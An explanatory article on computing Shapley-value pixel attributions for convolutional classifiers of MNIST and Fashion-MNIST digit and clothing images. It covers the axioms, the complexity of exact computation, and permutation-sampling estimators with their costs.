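# Shapley Values for the Pixels of MNIST-Style Image Classifiers: Cost, Estimation and Meaning

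## Digit images, convolutional networks and the Shapley value

A Shapley explanation of an image classifier divides the credit for one prediction among the pixels of the image. The classifier gives the image a probability for each class, say 0.97 for "eight", and the explanation gives each pixel a number for how much it raised or lowered that probability. Arranged as an image, these numbers form an attribution map. The rule for dividing the credit comes from cooperative game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members, and researchers began to apply it to single predictions of machine-learning models around 2009.

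### The images and the network

MNIST is a set of 70,000 digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students, with 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and belongs to one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. The set's makers scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and put its centre of mass at the centre of the image, so the outer rim of nearly every image is black. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) introduced MNIST in a paper on reading documents with neural networks.

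Fashion-MNIST uses the same format as MNIST for images of 70,000 products from the online shop Zalando, in ten classes that include trousers, coats, sandals and bags. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, designed it so that a program written for MNIST needs only a new download address. They trimmed small product photographs, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels and inverted the brightness, which turned the pale studio background almost black. A garment therefore reaches both edges of the image along its longer side, while a digit usually doesn't touch the edges. Fashion-MNIST is also harder to classify. In their tests, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings. Both datasets are still used as benchmarks, for example in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics*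 (2026), which keeps the original image size and split.

The usual classifier for such images is a small convolutional neural network. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, often 5 by 5, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. Because the same weights apply everywhere, the result is a new image that is bright wherever one local pattern occurs, such as the end of a stroke. A layer holds several of these grids, and training sets their weights. A pooling layer then shrinks each new image by keeping only the largest value, or the average, in every small block, which makes the network less sensitive to slight shifts of the digit. After one or two rounds of convolution and pooling, dense layers, in which every unit combines all the values from the layer before, produce ten scores. The softmax function turns these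 scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

LeNet-5, the network of LeCun and his co-authors, follows much the same plan. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, explained an MNIST network with two convolution layers, two dense layers and a ten-way softmax.

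### Sharing credit among pixels

When Shapley's rule is applied to an image, each pixel is a player. A coalition is a subset *S* of the pixels that count as present, while the rest count as missing. The value function *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output for the chosen class when only the pixels in *S* are present. Computing it takes at least one evaluation (one forward pass of the network). The marginal contribution of pixel *i* is the change in output when it joins the coalition, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*).

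A marginal contribution depends on the company. A pixel on the left side of an 8 may matter a good deal when the rest of the digit is there, since the shape without its left side resembles a 3. On an almost empty image the same pixel may change nothing. Shapley's answer is to average over all the coalitions that the pixel could join. With *N* for the set of all *n* pixels, the score of pixel *i* is

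$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, 1/*n*, and divides it equally among the coalitions of that size. A pixel's Shapley value is therefore the average, over sizes 0 to *n* − 1, of its average marginal contribution to coalitions of each size. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) start from this form in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* to derive their approximation. In a digit image, a pixel's average effect on a nearly blank square counts as much as its average effect on a nearly complete digit.

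An equivalent formula replaces subsets with orderings. Imagine that the pixels arrive one at a time in some order π, and let Pre<sub>*i*</sub>(π) be the pixels that arrive before *i*. Then

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all *n*! orderings. The two formulas agree because a given coalition *S* arrives ahead of pixel *i*, with everything else behind it, in exactly |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orderings.

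To illustrate the rule with three pixels, suppose that the output is 1 when pixel *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* are present, and 0 otherwise. In each of the six orderings, a single pixel raises the output from 0 to 1 and is assigned all the credit.

| Order of arrival | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* | Credit to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
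| *b*, *a*, *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The subset formula gives the same result. Pixel *a* adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to either coalition of one pixel and 1 to the coalition of two, so its Shapley value is the mean of 0, 1 and 1, which is 2/3. Pixel *b* adds 0 to the empty coalition, an average of 1/2 to the coalitions of one pixel (1 to {*a*} and 0 to {*c*}) and 0 to {*a*, *c*}, so its value is the mean of 0, 1/2 and 0, which is 1/6.

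A method that needs less computation would delete one pixel at a time from the full image and record the drop in output. In this example, the output falls to 0 without *a* but stays at 1 without *b* or without *c* alone. Both *b* and *c* would score zero, although the output cannot reach 1 unless at least one of them is present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used an even smaller example to criticize the explanation methods of their day. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either input leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one input at a time scores both as irrelevant. With both inputs hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. The Shapley value splits the remaining 1/4 evenly, giving each input 1/8.

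They also derived the scores from interactions between features. A group's interaction is the part of its joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for. The members of the group share it equally, and a feature's score is the sum of its shares. In the three-pixel example, the pairs {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} each have an interaction of 1. The full trio has an interaction of −1, because adding a second partner to *a* has no further effect. Pixel *a* therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3, and *b* gets 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6.

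### Four properties, and what they are relative to

The argument for the Shapley value over other ways of averaging is that only it has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the scores of all pixels add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the output on the full image minus the output with every pixel missing. In Shapley's games an empty coalition is worth nothing, but a digit classifier returns ten probabilities even for an empty image, so *v*(∅) has to be subtracted. Symmetry means that two pixels receive equal scores if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. The null player property means that a pixel scores zero if it never changes the output, whatever other pixels are present. Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two networks, its attribution map is the same weighted sum of their maps.

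Shapley needed only three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, the efficiency axiom applies to any coalition that by itself determines the worth of all the others, and it requires the members of that coalition to share all of its worth. The null-player property, that a useless pixel gets a value of zero, follows because adding such a pixel to the coalition leaves the total unchanged.

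All of this holds with respect to *v*, which the analyst constructs. A neural network takes 784 numbers as input and has no setting for "pixel absent". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn against confusing properties of the game with properties of the model. If missing pixels are filled with values that are plausible given the visible ones, a pixel that the network ignores can still receive credit, because its brightness carries information about neighbours that the network does use. This does not contradict the theorem, because the pixel is not a null player in that game.

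Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they replace missing pixels and how they estimate the average over coalitions, whose number doubles with every added pixel. The replacement may be a fixed baseline such as black, values from other images, or the estimate of a surrogate network. When two maps of the same digit disagree, more evaluations can shrink the estimation error, but they cannot settle a disagreement about replacement, because the maps then estimate different quantities. For example, in a linear classifier, where the scores can be computed exactly, a pixel of brightness *x* and weight β scores β*x* against a black baseline and β(*x* − 1) against a white one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that the choice of value function substantially affects the scores.

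### One prediction or a whole data set

So far the value function has concerned one image and one class. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call such explanations local and use "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour across a data set. In a linear classifier, a pixel's weight β is a natural global measure, while β*x* is the pixel's local contribution in one image and is zero when the pixel is black.

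Shapley's formula can also give global explanations if *v* is changed, for example to measure how much a set of pixels reduces the classifier's error over all the test images. Each score then describes a pixel position across all the images. This loses detail on MNIST, because the central pixel lies on the stroke of most ones and in the empty middle of most zeros, yet it receives a single score for both.

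### From tables to red and blue maps

In 2009, Štrumbelj and co-workers first proposed explaining a prediction by how it changes across all subsets of features, and they retrained the classifier for every subset. In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the trained classifier and replaced the ignored features with random values, so the method needed only the classifier's inputs and outputs. They tested it on tabular data, and one explanation for their widest table, which had 279 columns, could take more than an hour. They judged the method less suitable for models with several hundred features or more, which include classifiers that take the pixels of a digit image as features.

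Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, then argued that several existing explanation methods share one additive form, a starting value plus one score per feature. Their 2017 paper identified six such methods and proved that, within this form, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The starting value and the scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. They named the result SHAP, and their free software of the same name did much to spread its use.

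The software also set the standard look of the maps, in which red pixels raise the output for a class and blue pixels lower it. A digit normally comes with ten maps, one per class, since one can ask about the evidence for "three" even in an image that the network classifies as an eight. If the maps explain probabilities, the ten exact scores of any one pixel add up to zero by linearity, because the ten probabilities add up to 1 for every coalition.

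Blank pixels can have nonzero Shapley values. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, a tutorial with two MNIST networks, repeats two examples from the SHAP documentation. The blank middle of a zero counts in favour of "zero", and the gap at the top of a four distinguishes it from a nine. Blank areas can receive nonzero values only if the replacement values differ from the image there. With an all-black baseline, a blank pixel is black whether it is present or missing, so its value is exactly zero.

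Colour strength is also relative. The tutorial used the same palette for two images of a 2, although their ranges of scores differed by a factor of about ten. For one of these images, the most prominent marks were on the map for "seven", the runner-up. The tutorial's weaker network, with 87% accuracy, misclassified a zero as a five by a margin of barely one percentage point. Its map for "zero" still showed the empty middle in red, while its map for "five" had only a few red pixels and no obvious interpretation.

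## Why exact Shapley values cannot be computed for 784 pixels

Applying the subset formula directly requires the classifier's output on every coalition of pixels. Each of the 784 pixels is either present or missing, so there are 2<sup>784</sup> coalitions, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. Each coalition needs to be evaluated only once, because the stored outputs can be reused for every pixel's score. There are far more orderings of the pixels than coalitions. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, put the number for an MNIST image at about 3.2 × 10<sup>1930</sup>. Many orderings pass through the same coalitions, so an exact calculation uses subsets to avoid repeating work.

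The table gives the time for one image on a machine that completes a million evaluations a second, with one evaluation per coalition.

| Players | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| 25 | 3.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 34 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 580,000 years |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>106</sup> years |
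| 784 | 1.0 × 10<sup>236</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>222</sup> years |

With a black baseline, the black pixels can be left out of the game without changing the other scores. At most the 400 pixels in the box around the digit then remain, which is the case shown in the row for 400 players. That is still far too many to compute exact Shapley values.

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players. They computed exact values for a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs (age, sex and 16 voice measurements), using 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test cases. For DNA sequences of 200 letters and for MNIST digits, they estimated the values by sampling. The limit has moved little since. In *Verified SHAP* (2026), Boetius, Bassan and colleagues found that plain enumeration ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card for tables with more than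 about 2<sup>20</sup> coalitions. Their own method, which bounds the output for whole groups of coalitions at once, computed exact values for 2<sup>25</sup> coalitions in about five minutes.

### Models with a shortcut

For some models one can find the average without listing the coalitions. The simplest is a linear classifier, whose score for a class is *b* + Σ β<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the brightness of pixel *j* and β<sub>*j*</sub> its weight. Let *r*<sub>*j*</sub> be the brightness that replaces pixel *j* when it is missing. When pixel *i* joins a coalition, the terms of all the other pixels stay as they were and cancel, which leaves

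$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\beta_i\,(x_i-r_i).$$

The right-hand side does not contain *S*, so a pixel's contribution is the same whichever other pixels are present. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of 2<sup>783</sup> equal contributions, and therefore equals that contribution. A pixel with weight 0.5, brightness 0.8 and replacement 0.1 always scores 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35, and the whole map takes 784 subtractions and 784 multiplications. Deleting one pixel at a time from the full image gave misleading zeros in the three-pixel example, but it gives exact Shapley values here.

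Exact Shapley values can also be computed for decision trees, but for a different reason. A tree puts an image through a chain of yes-or-no tests, each on the brightness of one pixel, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Since every image reaches exactly one leaf, the tree's output can be written as a sum over leaves, where each leaf contributes its stored value if the image passes every test on the path to it, and zero otherwise. Because Shapley values are linear, they can be computed for each leaf separately and then added.

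For one leaf and a fixed baseline, only the pixels tested on the leaf's path matter. If *a* of them pass their tests only when present, *b* pass only when missing, and the rest pass either way, a coalition reaches the leaf when it contains all of the *a* pixels and none of the *b* pixels. When pixels are added in random order, each of the *a* pixels has probability (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! of arriving after the other *a* − 1 and before all *b*, which makes the coalition reach the leaf. Each of the *b* pixels has probability *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! of arriving after all *a* and before the other *b* − 1, which stops the coalition from reaching it. For a leaf with value 0.9, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the two pixels that must be present get 0.15 each and the one that must be missing gets −0.30. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and the length of the paths.

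### What complexity theory rules out

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, here the number of pixels and the size of the model. Both shortcuts above run in polynomial time. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, such as the number of ways to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points match. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. NP-hardness is defined in the same way, but for problems of deciding whether a solution exists. Both kinds of hardness describe the worst case in a class of models, so exact Shapley values may still be easy to compute for a particular network.

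Game theorists knew of this difficulty long before SHAP. Deng and Papadimitriou published a #P-hardness proof for Shapley values in 1994, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) cites it among several such proofs. For classifiers, whether exact computation is hard depends on the model and on how one fills in the missing pixels.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) first considered missing features that take random values independently of one another. They proved that the Shapley values are then exactly as hard to compute as the model's expected output. They are at least as hard because, by efficiency, subtracting all the scores from the output on the full image leaves the expected output with every feature missing.

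The other direction takes more work. For features that are 0 or 1, let *V*<sub>*k*</sub> be the sum of *v*(*S*) over all coalitions of size *k* among *m* features. Now raise the probability that each feature takes its value in the explained image from *p* to (*p* + *z*)/(1 + *z*), and call the new expected output *E*<sub>*z*</sub>. Then

$$(1+z)^m E_z = V_0+V_1z+\dots+V_mz^m.$$

Computing *E*<sub>*z*</sub> for *m* + 1 values of *z* gives *m* + 1 linear equations, which can be solved for every *V*<sub>*k*</sub>. Scoring one pixel of a black-and-white digit means doing this twice for the other 783 pixels, once with the scored pixel switched on and once with it switched off. This takes 1,568 expected outputs instead of 10<sup>236</sup> coalitions.

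The remaining difficulty is computing the expected output. For a linear model, it is the output on the average image. For a decision tree, it is a sum over leaves, because each image reaches exactly one leaf. Logistic regression passes a linear score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>), to get a probability, and this step makes the expected output #P-hard to compute even if every input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. It is also #P-hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid units, since each unit is a logistic regression. Softmax with two classes is the sigmoid function, so a linear digit classifier has a shortcut for its raw scores but no general one for its probabilities.

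Arenas and colleagues identified the structure that makes exact Shapley values tractable for decision trees by studying classifiers built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Such a circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate depend on separate sets of features, and deterministic if no example makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. Any binary decision tree can be rewritten as a circuit with both properties. If the features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm computes exact Shapley values for these circuits, but dropping either property makes the problem #P-hard. For some circuits that lack determinism, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can even decide which of two features has the higher Shapley value.

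Pixels are not independent, however, and explanations of digits usually use other rules for missing pixels. Splicing fills them in from another image in the data, regardless of the visible pixels. Conditional removal averages over images that agree with the visible pixels. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared these rules with a fixed baseline in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They proved that even with a fixed baseline, computing Shapley values is intractable for networks with sigmoid units and for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant if the result is positive, and zero otherwise.

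Their theorems are not stated for convolutional networks, but computing exact Shapley values is hard even for a single ReLU unit. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, studied games in which a coalition is worth max(0, *w*(*S*) − *w*<sub>0</sub>), where *w*(*S*) is the total weight of its members. With a black baseline, this is the output of one ReLU unit that takes pixels as inputs, where each pixel's weight in the game is its brightness times its weight in the network. In these games, deciding whether a player's Shapley value is below 1/2 is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP.

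The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. One doubles the numbers, adds a player of weight 1, and sets the threshold *w*<sub>0</sub> to the sum of the original list plus 1. The list 1, 1, which splits evenly, gives weights 2, 2 and 1 with threshold 3, and the last player's Shapley value is 1/3. The list 1, 2, which has no even split, gives weights 2, 4 and 1 with threshold 4, and the value is 1/2. In general, the value is below 1/2 only if an even split exists. The result extends to convolutional networks, because one can choose the weights so that convolution and pooling pass isolated bright pixels unchanged to such a unit in a dense layer.

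In the following table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false.

| Model | Fixed baseline | Splicing | Conditional removal over a data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, raw score | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree, or a sum of trees | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Majority vote of trees | hard | hard | hard |
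| Network with sigmoid or ReLU units | hard | hard | hard |

The last column holds even for a model that simply returns the brightness of one pixel, as Van den Broeck and colleagues showed.

### What a convolutional network lacks

A convolutional network with ReLU and max-pooling lacks the constant marginal contributions of a linear model and the separate, simple paths of a tree. A pixel's contribution to a unit's sum has no effect while the sum is below zero and full effect above it. In a pooling block, a pixel's effect vanishes when a neighbouring position has a larger value. Convolution windows overlap, so a pixel away from the edge enters 25 positions of a 5 by 5 filter. The dense layers then combine the results from all positions, so the pixels don't split into separate sets as features do in a decomposable circuit.

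A ReLU network divides the space of images into non-overlapping regions, like the leaves of a decision tree, and is linear within each region. But the boundaries of these regions depend on weighted sums of many pixels, whereas a tree tests one pixel at a time, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Exact Shapley values can be easy to compute for single parts of the network. Ancona and colleagues note that a max-pooling layer on its own needs only about *n*<sup>2</sup> evaluations for *n* inputs, but the Shapley values of separate layers do not generally combine into those of the whole network. A single ReLU unit is manageable too if its weights are small whole numbers. Coalitions with the same size and total weight are then interchangeable, so one can count them in a table without listing them. With many units, the table would have to track every unit's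 total at once.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. They found that computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units in a layer, is fixed, but remains hard if only the depth is fixed. Convolution layers are wide because a 5 by 5 filter has 24 × 24 = 576 positions on a digit image, and each position is a unit.

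Exact computation may still be feasible for some networks and images. Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for an MNIST network in 34 seconds, with 64 square patches as players, because the output was constant across many coalitions. No comparable result exists for 784 separate pixels.

### Three costs that multiply

The times in the first table are based on one evaluation per coalition, which is right only for a fixed baseline. With splicing, *v*(*S*) is an average over background images that supply the missing pixels in turn. A background of 100 images, a common choice, requires 100 evaluations per coalition, and the full MNIST training set requires 60,000. Conditional removal requires an integral over all possible values of the missing pixels, weighted by their probability given the visible ones. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement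 Learning*, point out that this distribution is unknown for images, so any calculation has to start from an estimate of it.

The difficulty of computing one coalition's value and the number of coalitions are separate obstacles, and Van den Broeck and colleagues isolate each. For logistic regression with independent inputs, computing the single value *v*(∅) is already #P-hard. When the data set itself serves as the distribution, computing each *v*(*S*) takes one pass over the data, but computing the Shapley values is still #P-hard.

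The computation also grows in proportion to the number of images to explain. Explaining all ten classes adds almost no computation for a method that uses only the network's outputs, because one evaluation returns all ten probabilities, but a method that works backwards from a class score has to repeat the backward pass for each class. Even with only 18 players, exact values for all 10,000 test images, with 100 background images, would take 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> evaluations, or three days at a million evaluations a second.

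### How small a pixel's share is

Approximation is therefore unavoidable, and the number of pixels makes it harder too. By efficiency, the scores that explain a probability add up to at most 1. A total of 1 gives a mean score of 0.1 across ten features, but only about 0.0013 across 784 pixels. Individual scores can be much larger than the mean, since positive and negative scores cancel, but most pixels of a digit have small scores.

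An error of 0.01 is a tenth of the mean share with ten features, but nearly eight times the mean share with 784 pixels. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of the 784 will typically be around 0.03, so the strongest colours on the map could be noise. Guaranteed bounds have the same problem. For a table with 60 columns, Boetius and colleagues could bound each score to within 10% of the network's output, but on a digit with an output near 1, that margin would be almost 80 times the mean share.

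Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it from 0.01 to a tenth of a pixel's mean share takes about 6,000 times as many samples.

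## Estimating by random orderings of pixels, from 2009

A Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the pixels, so a random sample of orderings gives an estimate of it, much as a poll of a few thousand voters estimates the opinion of millions. Mann and Shapley used this idea in 1960 to study voting power in the American electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed it into a general method for cooperative games, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko used sampling a year later to avoid the exponential cost of explaining single predictions. The method, permutation sampling, scores the pixels of a digit image in four steps:

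1. Shuffle the 784 pixels into a random order.
2. Start with every pixel missing and record the network's output for the chosen class.
3. Put the pixels back one at a time in that order, evaluate the network after each, and credit the change in output to the pixel just added.
4. Repeat with fresh orderings and average each pixel's credits.

One ordering takes 785 evaluations, one for the empty coalition and one after each pixel joins. This is enough to score every pixel, because each output between the first and last is used twice, once as the output after a pixel joins and once as the output before the next pixel joins. Scoring the pixels separately, with two evaluations each, would take 1,568. With a black baseline, pixels that are black in the image can also be skipped, so a digit with 150 non-black pixels needs only 151 evaluations per ordering.

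With splicing, one can draw a new background image for each ordering instead of averaging over a hundred for every coalition. The choice of background adds a second source of random error, but the expected scores stay the same.

Within one ordering, the credits add up exactly to the output on the full image minus the output on the empty one, because the outputs in between cancel. The averaged scores therefore have the right total after a single ordering, even though most of them are still far off, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

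### Why the average converges

The shuffle makes all 784! orderings equally likely, so a pixel's expected credit is its average credit over all orderings, which is its Shapley value. The credit from a single ordering is therefore an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, meaning that its errors average to zero. In the earlier example with three pixels, pixel *b* gets a credit of 1 in one of the six orderings and 0 in the other five, which averages to its Shapley value of 1/6.

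The average settles faster when a pixel's marginal contribution varies less across orderings. If pixel *i*'s contribution has standard deviation σ<sub>*i*</sub>, the average over *m* independently sampled orderings has variance σ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>/*m* and standard error (the typical size of its random error) σ<sub>*i*</sub>/√*m*. For pixel *b* in the example, σ<sub>*b*</sub> is 0.37, so the standard error is 0.037 after 100 orderings and 0.0037 after 10,000.

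With a fixed baseline, all of this variation comes from interactions between pixels. In a linear classifier, a pixel contributes the same amount in every ordering, so σ is zero and one ordering gives exact scores. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues therefore left linear models out of their comparison of sampling methods in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021).

### The worst case

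Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of orderings that is sufficient for any network. It limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded random numbers strays far from its expected value. If the output is a probability, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, and the inequality becomes

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where φ̂<sub>*i*</sub> is the estimate from *m* orderings and ε the largest error one will accept. For a guarantee that covers all the pixels at once, the 784 failure probabilities together must not exceed 5%. This gives

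$$784\cdot 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln 31{,}360.$$

The logarithm is about 10.35, so ε = 0.001 requires about 21 million orderings (2,000,000 × 10.35). These take about 16 billion evaluations, or four and a half hours per image at a million evaluations a second.

The number of pixels has little influence on this count, since the same guarantee for one pixel alone takes 7.4 million orderings. The allowed error matters far more, and raising it to 0.01 would reduce the count to 207,000. But that error is far too large for single pixels, since even 0.001 is about three quarters of a pixel's mean share of a probability.

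The bound is so high because it covers a pixel that raises the output by 1 in half of the orderings and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The 784 pixels cannot all vary nearly that much if the output mostly rises as pixels return. If it rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, the contributions in an ordering lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The variances of the 784 contributions therefore add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 1/784. A pixel with a variance of 1/784 has a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036, and the table shows its standard error.

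| Orderings | Evaluations | Standard error | Relative to the mean share of 1/784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78,500 | 0.0036 | 280% |
| 1,000 | 785,000 | 0.0011 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 7.9 million | 0.00036 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 79 million | 0.00011 | 9% |

If every pixel had this variance and the errors were normally distributed, about 20,000 orderings would keep all 784 errors below 0.001 with 95% confidence, a thousandth of the number from Hoeffding's inequality. Real networks need more orderings when the output rises and falls as pixels are added, and the contributions of the most influential pixels usually vary more than those of the average pixel.

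### Measured costs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

To get reference values for judging faster methods, Ancona and colleagues ran permutation sampling on LeNet-5 for 50 MNIST test images until it converged. This took "about 4 hours for 6M evaluations". They do not specify whether the 6 million evaluations are for each image or for all 50.

The 6 million evaluations were probably for each image, which would have taken five minutes. That gives about 7,600 orderings per image, which fits much better with a run to convergence. If 6 million were the total, each image received 120,000 evaluations, or only about 150 orderings, and the typical error could still be twice the mean share. The speed also suggests that the figure is per image. For their DNA sequences, the same authors ran about 800,000 iterations on each of 50 inputs in about 45 minutes, or nearly 15,000 a second. Six million evaluations per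 image in four hours would be about 21,000 a second, while six million in total would be only about 400.

Schut and colleagues (2026) measured convergence directly on Fashion-MNIST, with a fixed baseline and a small network of two convolution layers and two dense layers. For each of 40 images, they made two maps from independent runs of 10,000 orderings. They then divided the sum of the squared differences between the maps by the sum of the squared scores in one map. This ratio is 0 if the maps are identical and 1 if the other map is all zeros. Its average over the 40 images was close to zero. Both maps contain random error, so their expected squared difference is twice the expected squared error of either one.

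One ordering took 0.333 seconds on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, so 10,000 orderings take about 55 minutes per image, and the 21 million orderings of the worst case would take 80 days. This is about 2,400 evaluations a second, far fewer than the rate inferred for the older experiment. Speed depends partly on the program, for instance on how many images it sends through the network at once, so Ancona and colleagues compared methods by number of evaluations instead of time.

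Both experiments suggest that a small network needs about 10,000 orderings per image, which is practical for a few dozen reference maps. Explaining all 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST at 55 minutes each would take more than a year on one card. Larger images take longer because each ordering has more steps and each evaluation is slower. Schut and colleagues measured 696 seconds for a single ordering on the 50-layer network ResNet-50, with 150,528 colour values as players.

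### Getting more from each ordering

Random error falls only with the square root of the number of orderings, and halving the variance halves the number of orderings needed for a given error. Several methods reduce the variance by choosing the sample of orderings more carefully, without changing the Shapley value being estimated.

**Stratifying by coalition size.** A Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, but plain sampling leaves to chance how often a pixel lands at each position in the ordering. A pixel that matters only when half the digit is visible will score too high if it lands in the middle too often. Stratified sampling removes this error by fixing the number of samples at each position, leaving only the variation among coalitions of the same size.

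The same research group later added a rule for taking more samples at the positions where contributions vary most. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues report gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% at best.

The method is hard to apply to digits because it has a stratum for each pair of pixel and position, 614,656 in all. It needs at least two samples in each stratum to estimate how much the contributions vary. That makes 1.2 million contributions, as many as 1,568 complete orderings provide, before stratifying brings any gain. Each contribution also takes two evaluations when drawn singly, instead of about one in a complete ordering. Mitchell and colleagues had to leave the method out of their tests on tables with 90 and 107 columns, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit.

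**Reversing each ordering.** A simpler remedy is to follow each random ordering with its reverse. A pixel that arrives early in one then arrives late in the other. If ρ is the correlation between the pixel's two contributions, the variance after *m* orderings is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}(1+\rho),$$

so a negative correlation reduces the error at no extra cost. In the three-pixel example, pixel *a* gets a credit of 0 in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and 1 in the reverse. Over all pairs its correlation is −1/2, which halves the variance. For *b* it is −1/5, which cuts the variance by a fifth.

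The coalitions in the reversed ordering are the complements of those in the original, so this is a form of paired sampling, which also helps regression methods. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on decision-tree models for six tables with 8 to 107 columns, where they could compute the exact Shapley values. It had the lowest error of the existing methods on every table.

**Spreading orderings evenly.** Mitchell and colleagues then tried to improve on reversed pairs. An ordering gives each pixel a position from 1 to 784, and these positions are the coordinates of a point in 784-dimensional space. The points for all the orderings lie on one sphere, and each ordering is directly opposite its reverse. Random points leave gaps and form clusters, so spreading them more evenly should give a better average.

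One method draws random directions at right angles to one another, adds the opposite of each, and sorts each direction's coordinates to get an ordering. A batch for a digit can contain up to 1,566 orderings. Another method uses a Sobol sequence, a standard way to fill a space evenly with points. Two others, kernel herding and sequential Bayesian quadrature, add orderings one at a time, choosing each to resemble the earlier ones as little as possible. Under certain conditions, the error of kernel herding with *m* orderings falls as 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*.

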